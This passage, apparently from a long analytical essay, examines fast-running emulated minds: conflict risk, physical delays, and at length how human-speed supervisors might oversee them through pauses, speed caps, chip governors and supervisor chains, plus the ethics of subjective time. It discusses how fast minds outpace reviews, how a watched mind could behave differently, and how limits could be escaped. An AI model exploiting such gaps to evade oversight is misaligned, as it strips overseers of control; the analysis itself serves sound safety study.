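People who took no part in these contests could still suffer from them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their usual intervals, but as digital minds experience time, a human would have to live through an implausibly large number of them. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace and equally stable protection of people's livelihoods.

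They give no figures, but the cumulative risk is simple to calculate. A human life of 80 years spans 80,000 subjective years for minds at k = 1,000. If an upheaval happens once per subjective century, the human lives through 800 of them, or one about every five weeks. Someone with a 99% chance of getting through each one unharmed would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting through them all. For a 90% chance of getting through all 800 unharmed, the risk from each would have to be below about 1 in 7,600.

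The assumption that upheavals keep pace with subjective time is the argument's weak point. Some causes plausibly would keep pace because they happen mainly in minds, such as growing grievances, failing alliances and fading memories of the last war. Other causes, such as droughts and the build-up of an army, follow the ordinary calendar. Others may follow economic growth, which changes who is powerful enough to challenge whom. The table compares these possibilities for minds at k = 1,000 in an economy that doubles monthly. Its baseline is one upheaval per century at today's 15-year doubling time.

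| What upheavals keep pace with | Time between upheavals | Upheavals in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time | 5 weeks | 800 |
| Economic doublings | 7 months | About 140 |
| The ordinary calendar | 100 years | 0.8 |

History gives some reason to doubt the middle row. Economies have grown many times faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it, but wars and revolutions have not become proportionally more frequent. History offers no evidence about the top row, because everyone who has started a war has thought at about the same speed.

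An upheaval may also need several causes at once. If a war requires both a quarrel and an army, and the army takes ten years to build, then fast minds could quarrel every week and still fight only once a decade. A coup carried out entirely in software would not face this delay. So 800 is best read as an upper estimate for conflicts that fast minds can both start and finish inside computers. Even those conflicts would harm humans only if they affected something humans depend on, such as the banks that hold their savings.

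Digital minds might also be better at keeping the peace. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", artificial minds that rivals build together to enforce an agreement permanently. Copies of the same mind would keep enforcing it, without the generational turnover that weakens human treaties. The method fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other, and it could make a tyranny permanent as easily as a peace.

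### Stolen computers and expendable soldiers

An attacker would gain more from conquering a digital population than a human one. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a country's human population destroys its economy, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and take over what it produces. The attacker could then use the stolen machines to run more copies of its own minds, or to run its existing minds faster.

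In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends largely on this kind of theft. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors' computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. They also argue that publishing research methods and software makes emulation safer if computers can be secured, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour publishing.

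Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. At the 2026 memo's estimate of k = 5 on 20,000 graphics chips, an emulation on present hardware would be neither very fast nor cheap to copy, and governments would have time to react as both improved. If the scanning and neuroscience took another century while computers kept improving, the first emulations might be fast and numerous from the start. This is a good argument for having emulation before very fast hardware, but it leaves out other possible effects of a delay, such as better computer security, on which their other conclusions depend.

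Shulman is concerned with "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Suppose two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and either could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would be deterred, since each would face a 90% chance of death. Shulman argues that the loss would be no worse to a superorganism than its everyday deletions, because it could replace its members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war.

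Speed makes that recovery less attractive. Growing back from a tenth takes a little over three doublings. Even if hardware doubled every month, this would take more than three months, or about 280 subjective years at k = 1,000. The survivors could pause or slow down to shorten the subjective wait, but a rival that had kept its hardware would then have centuries of extra thinking time in which to attack them, so Shulman's superorganism is dangerous mainly when it has only one serious enemy.

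He also thinks superorganisms could help prevent war. Two powers that distrust each other could send joint teams of their copies to inspect each other's territory for treaty violations. The teams would regularly revert to an earlier saved state, so they could not bring home military secrets. Each power would have to trust the hardware running the joint teams, but not the other's inspectors.

### Weapons and factories stay slow

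A fast mind that wants to fight in the physical world has to wait for its equipment. Sandberg gives a way to measure the wait in processor cycles. If a machine has size L and signals travel through it at speed v, a command and its reply take 2L/v seconds. A processor running at frequency f completes

2L·f/v

cycles in that time. (Sandberg's paper prints f below the line, which would wrongly make the wait shorter for faster processors.) For a robot one metre long, with signals at two-thirds of the speed of light and a processor at four billion cycles a second, the wait is 40 cycles.

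That assumes the robot's parts respond instantly. Real parts take time to move, and larger ones usually take longer. If an arm needs 0.3 seconds to swing, the processor runs 1.2 billion cycles in that time. For the mind, the wait is the wall-clock time multiplied by k.

| Action | Wall-clock time | Wait at k = 1,000 | Wait at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a robot arm | 0.3 seconds | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
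| Missile from Islamabad to Delhi | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |
| Missile from Moscow to Washington | 30 minutes | 3 weeks | 57 years |
| Ship supplies across an ocean | 2 weeks | 38 years | 38,000 years |
| Build a factory | 3 years | 3,000 years | 3 million years |

Seeing is also harder for faster minds, because a camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often collects a thousandth of the light in each one. Since photons arrive at random, each picture is about 32 times noisier relative to its brightness. Sandberg concludes that speed suits small systems in bright, intense surroundings better than large ones that depend on weak and uncertain signals. For example, a general at k = 1,000 looking for submarines would spend most of the time waiting for more data.

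These delays limit the advantage of speed but don't remove it. A fast side could prepare for every likely battle before the first ship arrived, and design better weapons while its factories were still building the old ones. It could also win without firing anything, by breaking into the software that controls the other side's ships and factories.

Slow transport could make some conflicts more likely. Sandberg observes that an empire can't hold a province that can prepare its defences before the army arrives. If troops need 12 hours to reach a rebellious data centre, inhabitants running at k = 1,000 have 500 subjective days to change the passwords, rewrite the laws and negotiate with the neighbours. The usual remedy is to let local governors act without waiting for the capital, but they could also use that power to rebel.

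The rebels would still need electricity, so a slow army could stop every mind in a building at once by cutting the power cable, although the rebels could send backups elsewhere. Their speed would also make them easy to find, because at k = 1,000 the light-speed limit confines a single mind's hardware to about 300 metres.

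## Can people at human speed oversee faster minds?

Cutting the power stops a fast mind only if someone decides to do it in time. If a human-speed supervisor takes ten minutes to review a request, a mind running 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) has about a week of subjective time before the answer arrives.

| What the supervisor does | Wall-clock time | Time for a mind at k = 5 | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
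|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at a request and approves it | 20 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |
| Reviews a request | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 week | 19 years |
| Sleeps | 8 hours | 1.7 days | 11 months | 900 years |
| Waits for a monthly committee | 30 days | 5 months | 82 years | 82,000 years |

Fast minds also produce a great deal to check. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it. A mind at k = 1,000 then keeps 100 reviewers busy at every moment, day and night. In general,

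reviewers on duty = k × (time to check / time to do).

Hiring the hundred reviewers would deal with the volume, but each review would still take ten minutes, during which the mind would have a week of its own time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight of AI agents is hardest to scale up when tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify.

Rushed reviewers may approve decisions without properly checking them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers who approved the outputs of military targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, without examining how the system classified people. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and step in "while intervention can still alter the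 outcome". A person who gives a twenty-second approval of this kind does not have control by that definition.

### Two speed gaps

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg describes a gap between computation and control, and another between computation and human deliberation. The first exists because processors have become much faster, while signals still can't travel faster than light and machinery still takes time to move, so more and more computing happens between a command and its result. The second exists because people think and argue no faster than they used to.

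Slow machinery helps people supervise faster minds. A fast mind that wants a factory has to wait years for it to be built, which gives people time to visit the site and object. People's slow deliberation weakens oversight, especially where a decision can take effect without any physical step.

Sandberg's missile and trading examples show how little time people may have to make decisions. A missile takes five minutes to fly from Islamabad to Delhi, which is enough time to accept or reject a computer's warning but hardly enough to examine it. In high-frequency trading, people can't take part in individual decisions and have to write the rules beforehand.

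A market circuit breaker is a rule of this kind. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, exchanges set the threshold in calm times so that nobody has to choose it in a panic. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a similar rule paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

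Such rules would be harder to write for fast minds. During a 15-minute trading halt, traders running at k = 1,000 would have ten subjective days to prepare for the reopening. To give human regulators a chance to catch up, the exchange would have to pause the minds as well as the market. A rule also needs a trigger. Everyone can see a market price collapse, but there is no comparable number to watch when a mind is writing software or negotiating a contract. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a controller too slow to react has to rely on prediction, and may predict a complex, fast system badly.

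Slow supervisors might lose control even if nobody wanted them to. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, summarises an argument from *Control Inversion*, a paper about superintelligent AI by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. In Aguirre's example, a human chief executive runs at a fiftieth of the speed of their own company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company can do ten 40-hour weeks of work. The staff mean well, but they can't leave everything until morning, so they find ways to decide more and more without asking. Aguirre concludes that a comparable mismatch with superintelligence makes control "either impossible or meaningless".

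The analogy is convincing for approving decisions one at a time, but less so for control in general, because shareholders who meet once a year already control companies that make thousands of decisions a day. They keep a few large powers, such as dismissing the board, and rely on auditors who work at the company's pace. The owner of a fast mind's hardware could similarly keep the power to pause it, but would also need fast auditors.

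### Slowing the mind down

An operator could run a mind at k = 1 whenever somebody is watching, so that it experiences only ten minutes during a ten-minute review. If the emulation is sealed off from the outside world, the slow run is a representative sample of the fast one, because the mind goes through the same states at any speed. But a mind in contact with the outside world can tell that it has slowed down, so its behaviour while watched is weaker evidence of how it behaves at full speed.

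Slow, watched periods quickly use up the benefit of speed. If a fraction w of a mind's subjective time runs at k = 1 and the rest at a top speed K, its average run rate is

1 / (w + (1 − w)/K).

This is Amdahl's law again, with the watched hours in place of the serial work.

| Share of subjective time watched at k = 1 | Average run rate if the top speed is 1,000 | If the top speed is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
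| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

If a mind at k = 1,000 slows to human speed so that supervisors can watch one in every ten of its subjective hours, it loses about 99% of its overall speed, and the other nine hours still go unseen. Supervisors could instead record everything that reaches the mind and replay selected episodes slowly afterwards. This doesn't delay the mind's work, but the replay comes too late to prevent harm. Replaying may also be morally objectionable, because Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If so, replaying somebody's worst hour would put them through it again.

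Pausing a mind gives reviewers as long as they like, because no subjective time passes. A mind at k = 1,000 lives a subjective week in about ten minutes, so pausing it for a ten-minute review after each week would reduce its average speed to k = 500. It's less clear what reviewers could learn from a paused mind. Its state would fill several petabytes, which would take days to copy at 10 gigabytes a second, and nobody knows how to read a person's intentions from their synapses. Reviewers would mostly have to examine what the mind had written, built or asked for. Pausing also leaves whatever the mind was operating unattended, so it would be a bad way to supervise a mind that was flying a plane.

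The pause also has to come before the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents that face novel situations or take irreversible actions. This is a reason to tie pauses to particular actions instead of set times. A mind could think and draft at full speed, but stop automatically whenever it asked to move money, release software or start a machine. People would have time to consider each request if there were few enough.

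A more lasting way to slow a mind is to keep it on limited hardware. In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats this as a form of "stunting", or restricting an artificial mind's abilities or the information it can reach. He argues that a mind with too little capacity is useless, but one with too much may find a way to make itself more capable. According to a summary on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thinks any such limit has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to impose one afterwards.

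Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, suggest capping an AI's operations per second at the human brain's maximum and restricting its memory. They concede that the speed limit wouldn't be enough, because an AI at human speed could still be "qualitatively superintelligent". The limit also fails if the AI can upgrade its hardware or buy computing power online, which they assume other safeguards prevent.

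The concession about quality matters less for emulations. At k = 1, a faithful emulation of an ordinary person has ordinary human abilities, so a speed cap brings it back to human level, but the same cap can't do that for an AI of unknown design.

Even so, capping a mind's speed does not reduce what it can eventually work out. A sealed mind that would solve a problem in one year at k = 1,000 would solve it in a thousand years at k = 1. The cap delays the result, which helps only if people use the delay. It also does not limit the total amount of work, since an owner could run a thousand copies at k = 1. Those copies would overwhelm a supervisor with output just as one fast mind would, though none of them would get a week to think during a ten-minute review.

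A cap also handicaps whoever accepts it. In one week, a rival running at k = 1,000 gets 19 years of thinking, which could decide a conflict fought with software. Few companies or states would accept a cap unless their rivals did too. A mutual cap might be easier to agree on than it sounds, because where extra speed gives neither side an advantage, as in a negotiation between equally fast ems, both would save money by staying slow. Each would need a way to check that the other was doing so.

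### Speeding up the supervisors

A biological supervisor can't think faster on demand, but an emulated one could move to faster hardware to visit a fast subordinate, as the line bosses in *The Age of Em* do to meet their chief. At k = 1,000, an inspection that lasts an hour for the supervisor would take 3.6 seconds of wall-clock time.

A full-time supervisor running at k = 1,000 would finish a 25-year career in nine days of ordinary time. The supervisor would have lived those 25 years apart from the people who made the appointment, and somebody would then have to check that the supervisor still shared their aims.

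Companies that use AI to supervise AI face a similar problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that the volume and speed of AI output force human reviewers to either rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that AI monitors run the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

One possible answer is a chain of supervisors that divides the speed gap into smaller steps. A person at k = 1 could supervise an em at k = 10, who supervises one at k = 100, who supervises the mind at k = 1,000. If each review takes the supervisor ten subjective minutes, the mind under review waits 100 subjective minutes. The fastest mind would wait about a week if the person reviewed it directly.

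In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that a chain like this can't work for AI. He imagines a first-grader who decides to look after a fern because its fronds are pleasant. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on through a college graduate and a manager to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but in the end GM will look after the fern only as much as the people running the company happen to care about ferns.

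Aguirre argues against having each AI align a more powerful one. His argument is weaker against a chain of emulations, because each can run faster than the last without being smarter. Every supervisor could be a copy of the person at the slow end and start with the same values. The fast copies would change as they aged, but an operator could replace them with fresh copies every subjective month. The remaining danger is that copies share blind spots, so an argument that misled one would probably mislead them all.

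Bostrom and Shulman propose a different kind of fast supervisor, a digital inspector. It would have full access to a private machine, look for criminal activity, report whether it found any, and then discard its memories of the inspection, much as the copies in Shulman's treaty-inspection teams would. At k = 1,000, it could do a 40-hour week of inspection in 2.4 minutes. They add that its source code might be public, so that all parties could verify how it works.

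Publishing the code would reveal less about an emulated inspector than about a program that people wrote, because an emulation's character depends largely on trillions of synapses that nobody can read like source code. The parties could confirm that they had the inspector they agreed on, but they would have to judge its honesty from its conduct, as they would a person's. Making the inspector forget what it saw would also keep it from noticing a pattern across several machines, unless its reports contained more than a yes or no, and fuller reports protect less privacy.

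### Could anyone enforce a speed cap?

Regulators can count chips, even though they can't see an emulation's run rate from outside the building. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a cap on the total operations someone may use in a given period from a cap on their hardware's capacity. A hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations a second, for example, would allow five H100 chips.

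Only the hardware cap limits speed. Suppose an owner's monthly allowance is just enough to run one mind at k = 1 all month. The owner could use it all in one burst at k = 1,000, and the mind would live through its month in 43 minutes.

Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10^20 operations per second on running any AI system, with compulsory reporting above 10^18, which is roughly what 1,000 H100 chips can do. He has AI in mind, but the same calculation would apply to an emulation on the same chips. How fast an emulation could run under this limit depends on how much computing a brain needs. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite estimates of this by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Bostrom, though they print Moravec's at a millionth of its real value. The table adds the 2026 memo's hypothetical machine, counting the full capacity of its 20,000 chips, including the time they spend waiting.

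| Estimate | Operations per second needed at k = 1 | Highest run rate under Aguirre's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from robot vision | 10^14 | 1,000,000 |
| Bostrom, from the number of synapses | 10^17 | 1,000 |
| The 2026 memo's machine | 4 × 10^18 | 25 |

These are upper bounds, because network delays could keep the speed lower. But they differ by a factor of 40,000, so capping operations is a very poor substitute for capping k. If Moravec is right, regulators would have to limit each owner to about a tenth of one H100 to guarantee that nobody exceeded human speed, which would stop much ordinary computing.

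Aguirre would enforce his limit through the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, and a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could decide which other chips it connected to and how fast it ran a model. The governor could also license computing in small instalments, and the machine would stop when the licence ran out. This suits fast minds better than an emergency switch, because the machine stops even if nobody notices a problem. The instalments would have to be short, since a mind running at k = 1,000 experiences about 17 minutes every second. People could set the conditions for renewal, but software would have to issue the renewals. Aguirre suggests that renewals could require signatures from several governors, so that no single governor could lift the cap.

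He considers this practical because one firm makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another manufactures the vast majority of the chips. But more efficient software would weaken the limit. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If emulation software improved at that rate, a cap that allowed k = 25 at first would allow nearly k = 1,000 four years later. Analogue chips like BrainScaleS don't calculate in countable operations and can't slow to k = 1, so a human-speed cap would amount to a ban on minds running on them.

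Measuring the run rate itself means looking inside the machine. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. Their main reason is protection. Inside a single computer, someone could create, imprison, mistreat, copy or kill a mind with no outward sign, so they call for an equivalent of the services that guard against child abuse. They also want to be able to watch for dangerous AIs and enforce ordinary laws, such as a minimum wage, in a society where most people and most work are digital. The same access would let inspectors check a speed cap. (Whether a mind may refuse to be slowed is a separate question.)

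The objection is that this would destroy privacy. Searching the computer that runs an emulated person could expose every thought they have, whereas searching a human's computer exposes their letters and photographs. Bostrom and Shulman reply with the forgetful inspector, which would help if the people it inspected could trust it. They also acknowledge that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

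Aguirre's simpler reply is that, under his own scheme, chips would report how much computing they did without giving anyone access to data or models, and only large clusters would have to report. He still expects people to object. His reply works for counting operations, but no one could tell from the count how fast a mind ran or how its owner treated it, so it can't replace the inspections that Bostrom and Shulman want.

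How much privacy people would have to give up depends on how much hardware a fast mind needs. At the energy use Senk and colleagues report for BrainScaleS, a human brain at k = 1,000 would draw about 1,200 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Regulators could find it by its electricity use, without inspecting anyone's files. On hardware as efficient as a living brain, the same mind would draw a few tens of kilowatts, about as much as several electric cars charging at home, so regulators would have to search ordinary buildings to find it.

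## Does a faster mind live through more, in the sense that matters?

A faster mind probably does live through more in the sense that matters, though nobody has proved it. Several writers on digital minds conclude that a wall-clock hour of pain would be a thousand times as bad for an emulation at k = 1,000 as for a person at ordinary speed. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks they have no good argument for this. But the obvious alternative, measuring pain by the clock, has strange results too, especially for slow minds.

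### Two claims about subjective time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a fast AI and a human who are both in pain. They ask whether relieving the AI is more urgent because it suffers for a longer subjective time during each second of delay. They ask a similar question about prison sentences. Relieving the AI would be more urgent under their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which states that whenever the duration of an experience matters morally in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They offer the principle as an illustration and say they will not argue for it.

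To get numbers out of the principle, one also has to know how subjective duration depends on speed. Bostrom and Shulman hold that it is proportional to the speed of computation. Running the same computation in half the time, on their view, produces the same experience, in quantity as well as quality. For a pain of constant intensity, the two claims together give

badness = intensity × k × wall-clock time.

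Bostrom and Shulman's claim about experience is easier to defend than the moral principle, and someone could accept the claim but reject the principle. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, discusses a case in which every process in a person's mind slows down but their experience keeps its old pace. They would experience a conversation with you before it had happened. Experience must therefore slow down along with the brain activity that produces it, unless experience can be completely independent of that activity.

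### Buying more life

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Speed is one of nine ways they list that a digital mind might become one. A rich person today can buy only a few more years of life through better medical care, whereas a digital mind could buy faster hardware and fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year.

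Cost rises roughly in line with speed at first, so each subjective year would cost about as much as before, but one individual could benefit from far more money. If a subjective year costs $1,000 of computing, a mind at k = 1 can spend only $1,000 per calendar year on living, while a mind at k = 1,000 can spend $1 million and live through a thousand subjective years.

This question matters to people who think morality is about making existing people happy, not creating extra happy people. They may see no reason to give up resources so that somebody can make a million contented copies. But a slow digital mind that already exists would gain from running faster, so they would recognise its claim to resources.

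A simple utilitarian theory, followed strictly, would require humans to give everything to the super-beneficiaries, even if humanity died out as a result. Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of resources and humans got 0.01%, a utilitarian would lose almost nothing. Humans might also get more than 90% of what they could hope for, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

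How much speed adds to wellbeing also depends on what wellbeing is. In an exchange with Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter points out that many preferences are about the world, such as wanting one's children to do well. Running twice as fast doesn't satisfy such a preference twice as much. The formula above therefore applies best to pleasures and pains, and Mogensen concentrates on pain.

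### Feeling longer and being longer

Mogensen denies that a pain is worse because it feels longer, if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. He first distinguishes judged duration, how long someone believes an experience lasted, from felt duration. If a person is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five, the mistake has not spared them any pain. Experiments also suggest that judged and felt duration are distinct. For sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports of how quickly time seemed to pass are unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted, though the two are related for longer periods.

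Felt duration is awkward to apply to emulations, because a sealed emulation feels time passing at the normal rate whatever its speed. Mogensen accepts this, and tries instead to identify what changes in a person's mind when time seems to drag. He then asks whether other kinds of mind have more of it all the time. He examines two theories of what changes, and finds both attractive as psychology.

Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips defend the cognitivist theory, which holds that an event feels long when people think an unusual amount during it. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop when it really took a few seconds. On this theory, the student's thoughts had sped up, so the world seemed slow by comparison. Perception itself may not speed up. Stetson and colleagues found that people in free fall could not make out faster flickering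 than usual.

Mogensen argues that if felt duration is only a comparison between the pace of someone's thoughts and the pace of events around them, it has no importance of its own. It's hard to see why such a comparison should make a pain worse. Racing thoughts can make a pain worse by fixing attention on it or stirring up dread, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense.

Emulations offer further support for his view. An emulation at k = 1,000 that watches through a camera as a mug falls has a huge number of thoughts for each outside event. If an operator switches off the camera and puts the emulation in a virtual office at the same k, the number of thoughts per event around it returns to normal. Nobody would think this change had made its headache a thousand times less bad. But the example also shows that Bostrom and Shulman do not have the cognitivist theory in mind. Raising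 k speeds up the pain along with the thoughts, so an argument based only on the speed of thoughts does not refute them.

### Experience in frames

The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested in 1864 that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has developed a modern version. On this theory, an event feels longer the more frames it fills.

Some evidence supports the idea of frames. People looking at a spinning disk in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wagon wheels do in films. Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of lines that shifted briefly to one side and then to the other. If the two shifts came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out. With three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, though the last two were much closer together. This suggests that the brain updates conscious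 vision in batches.

Mogensen argues that more frames of pain do not obviously mean more pain, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and counting frames gives absurd results for it. If each unbroken stretch of its experience is one frame, eight continuous hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. He therefore looks for another reason the number of frames might matter, and finds two candidates.

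A mind with faster frames might feel peaks of pain that a mind with slower frames would blur. Suppose the badness of pain rises with the square of its intensity, and a pain alternates equally between an intensity of 2 and an intensity of 8. If a mind blurs the two, it feels a steady 5, with a badness of 25. If it feels them separately, the average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. But a steady pain has no peaks, so this effect can't show that longer-feeling pains are worse in general.

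The other possibility is that people are unconscious between frames without noticing. Suppose each conscious moment lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y. Pain then fills only a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. Packing the moments closer together can at most fill all of it, which makes the pain worse by a factor of no more than

(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

If conscious moments and the gaps between them are equally long, extra frames can at most double the pain. For extra frames to make it a thousand times worse, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the moments, so a person awake for 16 hours would be conscious for only 58 seconds.

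The bound also assumes that the moments keep their length while the gaps shrink. Mogensen knows of no reason to believe this, and for an emulation it is probably false. If an operator raises k, moments and gaps shorten by the same factor, so pain fills the same share of each hour and nothing gets worse. In any case, as he points out, the pain is worse on this explanation because it fills more clock time, so the explanation measures pain by the clock.

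Mogensen gives a shorter version of his case in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. A commenter there asks what follows if conscious moments have no length. Even in the worst agony, their lengths would add up to zero, so one would have to count the moments instead, and twice as many would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen calls the objection interesting and says he needs to think more about it. It could apply to emulations, which compute in separate steps, but nobody knows whether a step of computation corresponds to a moment of experience.

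### What flickering lights can show

Animals might seem to offer a test, since some see much faster than people do. A light that flickers about 60 times a second looks steady to a human. The threshold is about 15 for a leatherback turtle, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft estimated that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He put the chance that such differences between species are morally relevant at about 70%.

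Schukraft, in *The Subjective Experience of Time*, calls this research "quite speculative" and reports that only a handful of studies have directly tested for differences in how fast time seems to pass for people, and none have done so in other animals. Flicker rates measure how finely an animal's vision separates events in time, which may have little to do with how long its pain seems to last. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, observes that human hearing separates events much more finely than human vision, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing than in vision.

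Mogensen puts the chance of morally relevant differences at 10–30%. He is more doubtful than Schukraft that differences in how fast animals experience time matter morally, but no more doubtful that they exist, so more data on flicker would not settle their disagreement.

Schukraft's moral argument is an analogy with intensity. If two animals receive the same electric shock and one feels it more, what matters is how bad it feels, not how strong the current is. Perhaps, in the same way, what matters about duration is how long an experience feels, not how long it lasts by the clock. Mogensen replies that the analogy compares the wrong things. The counterpart of the current's strength is how long a hand touches a hot stove, and the counterpart of the felt shock is how long the burning sensation lasts afterwards. A clock can measure both. His reply defeats the analogy but gives no positive reason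 to measure duration by the clock.

### Simone's life, replayed

Many people who accept Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle do so because of emulations, and Mogensen addresses that case with a thought experiment. Tiny probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times on a computer, with one run taking less than an hour and another taking decades. If the simulations are conscious and each performs exactly the same computations, it is natural to think that they all contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. If so, wall-clock time can't be the right measure, because it differs between the runs.

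One argument for treating the runs as equal is that Simone could never tell them apart. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) gives a simple version of this argument, which is that two experiences that feel exactly the same are equally good or bad.

Mogensen replies that we have to decide which moments to compare before we can call two experiences of different lengths indistinguishable. Suppose one run of Simone's 80-year life takes an hour and another takes 80 years. The runs are easy to tell apart if we compare them by clock time, because after ten minutes one Simone is 13 and the other is a newborn. They match perfectly if we compare them by subjective time, but choosing that comparison assumes that subjective time is what counts.

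Mogensen gives a counterexample to the idea that two experiences are equally good or bad if there is some way to pair up their moments so that each pair matches. In one case, a mind with almost no memory feels an unchanging pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In the other, the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. Because all the moments are alike, each time t in the short pain can be paired with a matching time 2t in the long one. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

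That refutes the general rule, but it does less damage to the claim about Simone. Mogensen does not say whether the two-second mind runs at the same speed as the one-second mind. If it does, its brain does twice as much while in pain, and anyone who measures pain by subjective time will agree that it suffers more. If it runs at half speed, so that the same activity takes twice as long, the example is the same as Simone's case, and it is no longer obvious that the longer pain is worse. A defender of subjective time can therefore require that the two runs go through the same underlying steps, as Simone's do, as well as having matching moments.

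The argument from identical computation starts with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves through a series of configurations, and the model doesn't specify how long it stays in each. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the time it takes should make no difference to the experience.

Mogensen answers that this argument depends on a gap in the computational theory of mind, not on a fact about minds. Critics have long complained that the theory leaves out time, and its defenders reply by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Conscious experience happens in time, so a theory without time must be incomplete.

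The commenter who raised preferences tries to avoid the problem by leaving out computation. If two physically identical brains go through the same events, one twice as fast and for half as long, the commenter argues that any plausible theory should imply the same amount of pleasure and pain in both. Mogensen replies that the same objection applies if the only reason for this verdict is that the two brains fit the same timeless description. He adds that he has shown only that this is a bad reason for the verdict, not that the verdict is false. When the commenter asks what a timeless model fails to explain, Mogensen answers that it fails to explain only the fact that experience unfolds in time, which he grants might not matter ethically.

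Mogensen has shown that Simone's case can't prove that subjective time is the right measure, but he has given no reason to think the hour-long run contains less pain than the 80-year one. Anyone who found the two equally bad before hearing the arguments can reasonably still think so.

### Lee's missing measure

Lee is more drawn than Mogensen to the view that subjective time matters, but does not end up accepting it. Suppose you must spend an hour in pain and can choose whether somebody first doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain. Lee writes that the commonsense choice is to decline, because the faster hour would be just like two ordinary ones.

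It is hard to say what the faster hour has more of. Lee argues that a stretch of experience has no built-in felt length, though most people assume it has one, as a piece of string has a length. If the whole of experience had one such length, an illusion that made a sound seem longer should also make whatever the person was seeing at the time seem longer, but experiments suggest that it doesn't. The flow of information through the mind can't be the measure either, because closing your eyes cuts that flow dramatically without making time seem to speed up.

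Lee's main argument is about how experience represents time. On Lee's "atomic" view, a person hears a melody through a series of brief experiences, each presenting several notes as coming one after another. Each brief experience has its own sense of duration, and the series has no further feeling of length.

This leads to what Lee calls a paradox. Two people, Quickly and Slowly, each feel equally intense pain for five minutes. Slowly's brain works faster, so the five minutes seem longer to Slowly. But at every moment their pains are exactly alike, so nothing in the pains themselves makes Slowly's worse. By the same reasoning, five minutes of constant pain feels no different from 15 minutes of it, because each moment of one matches a moment of the other.

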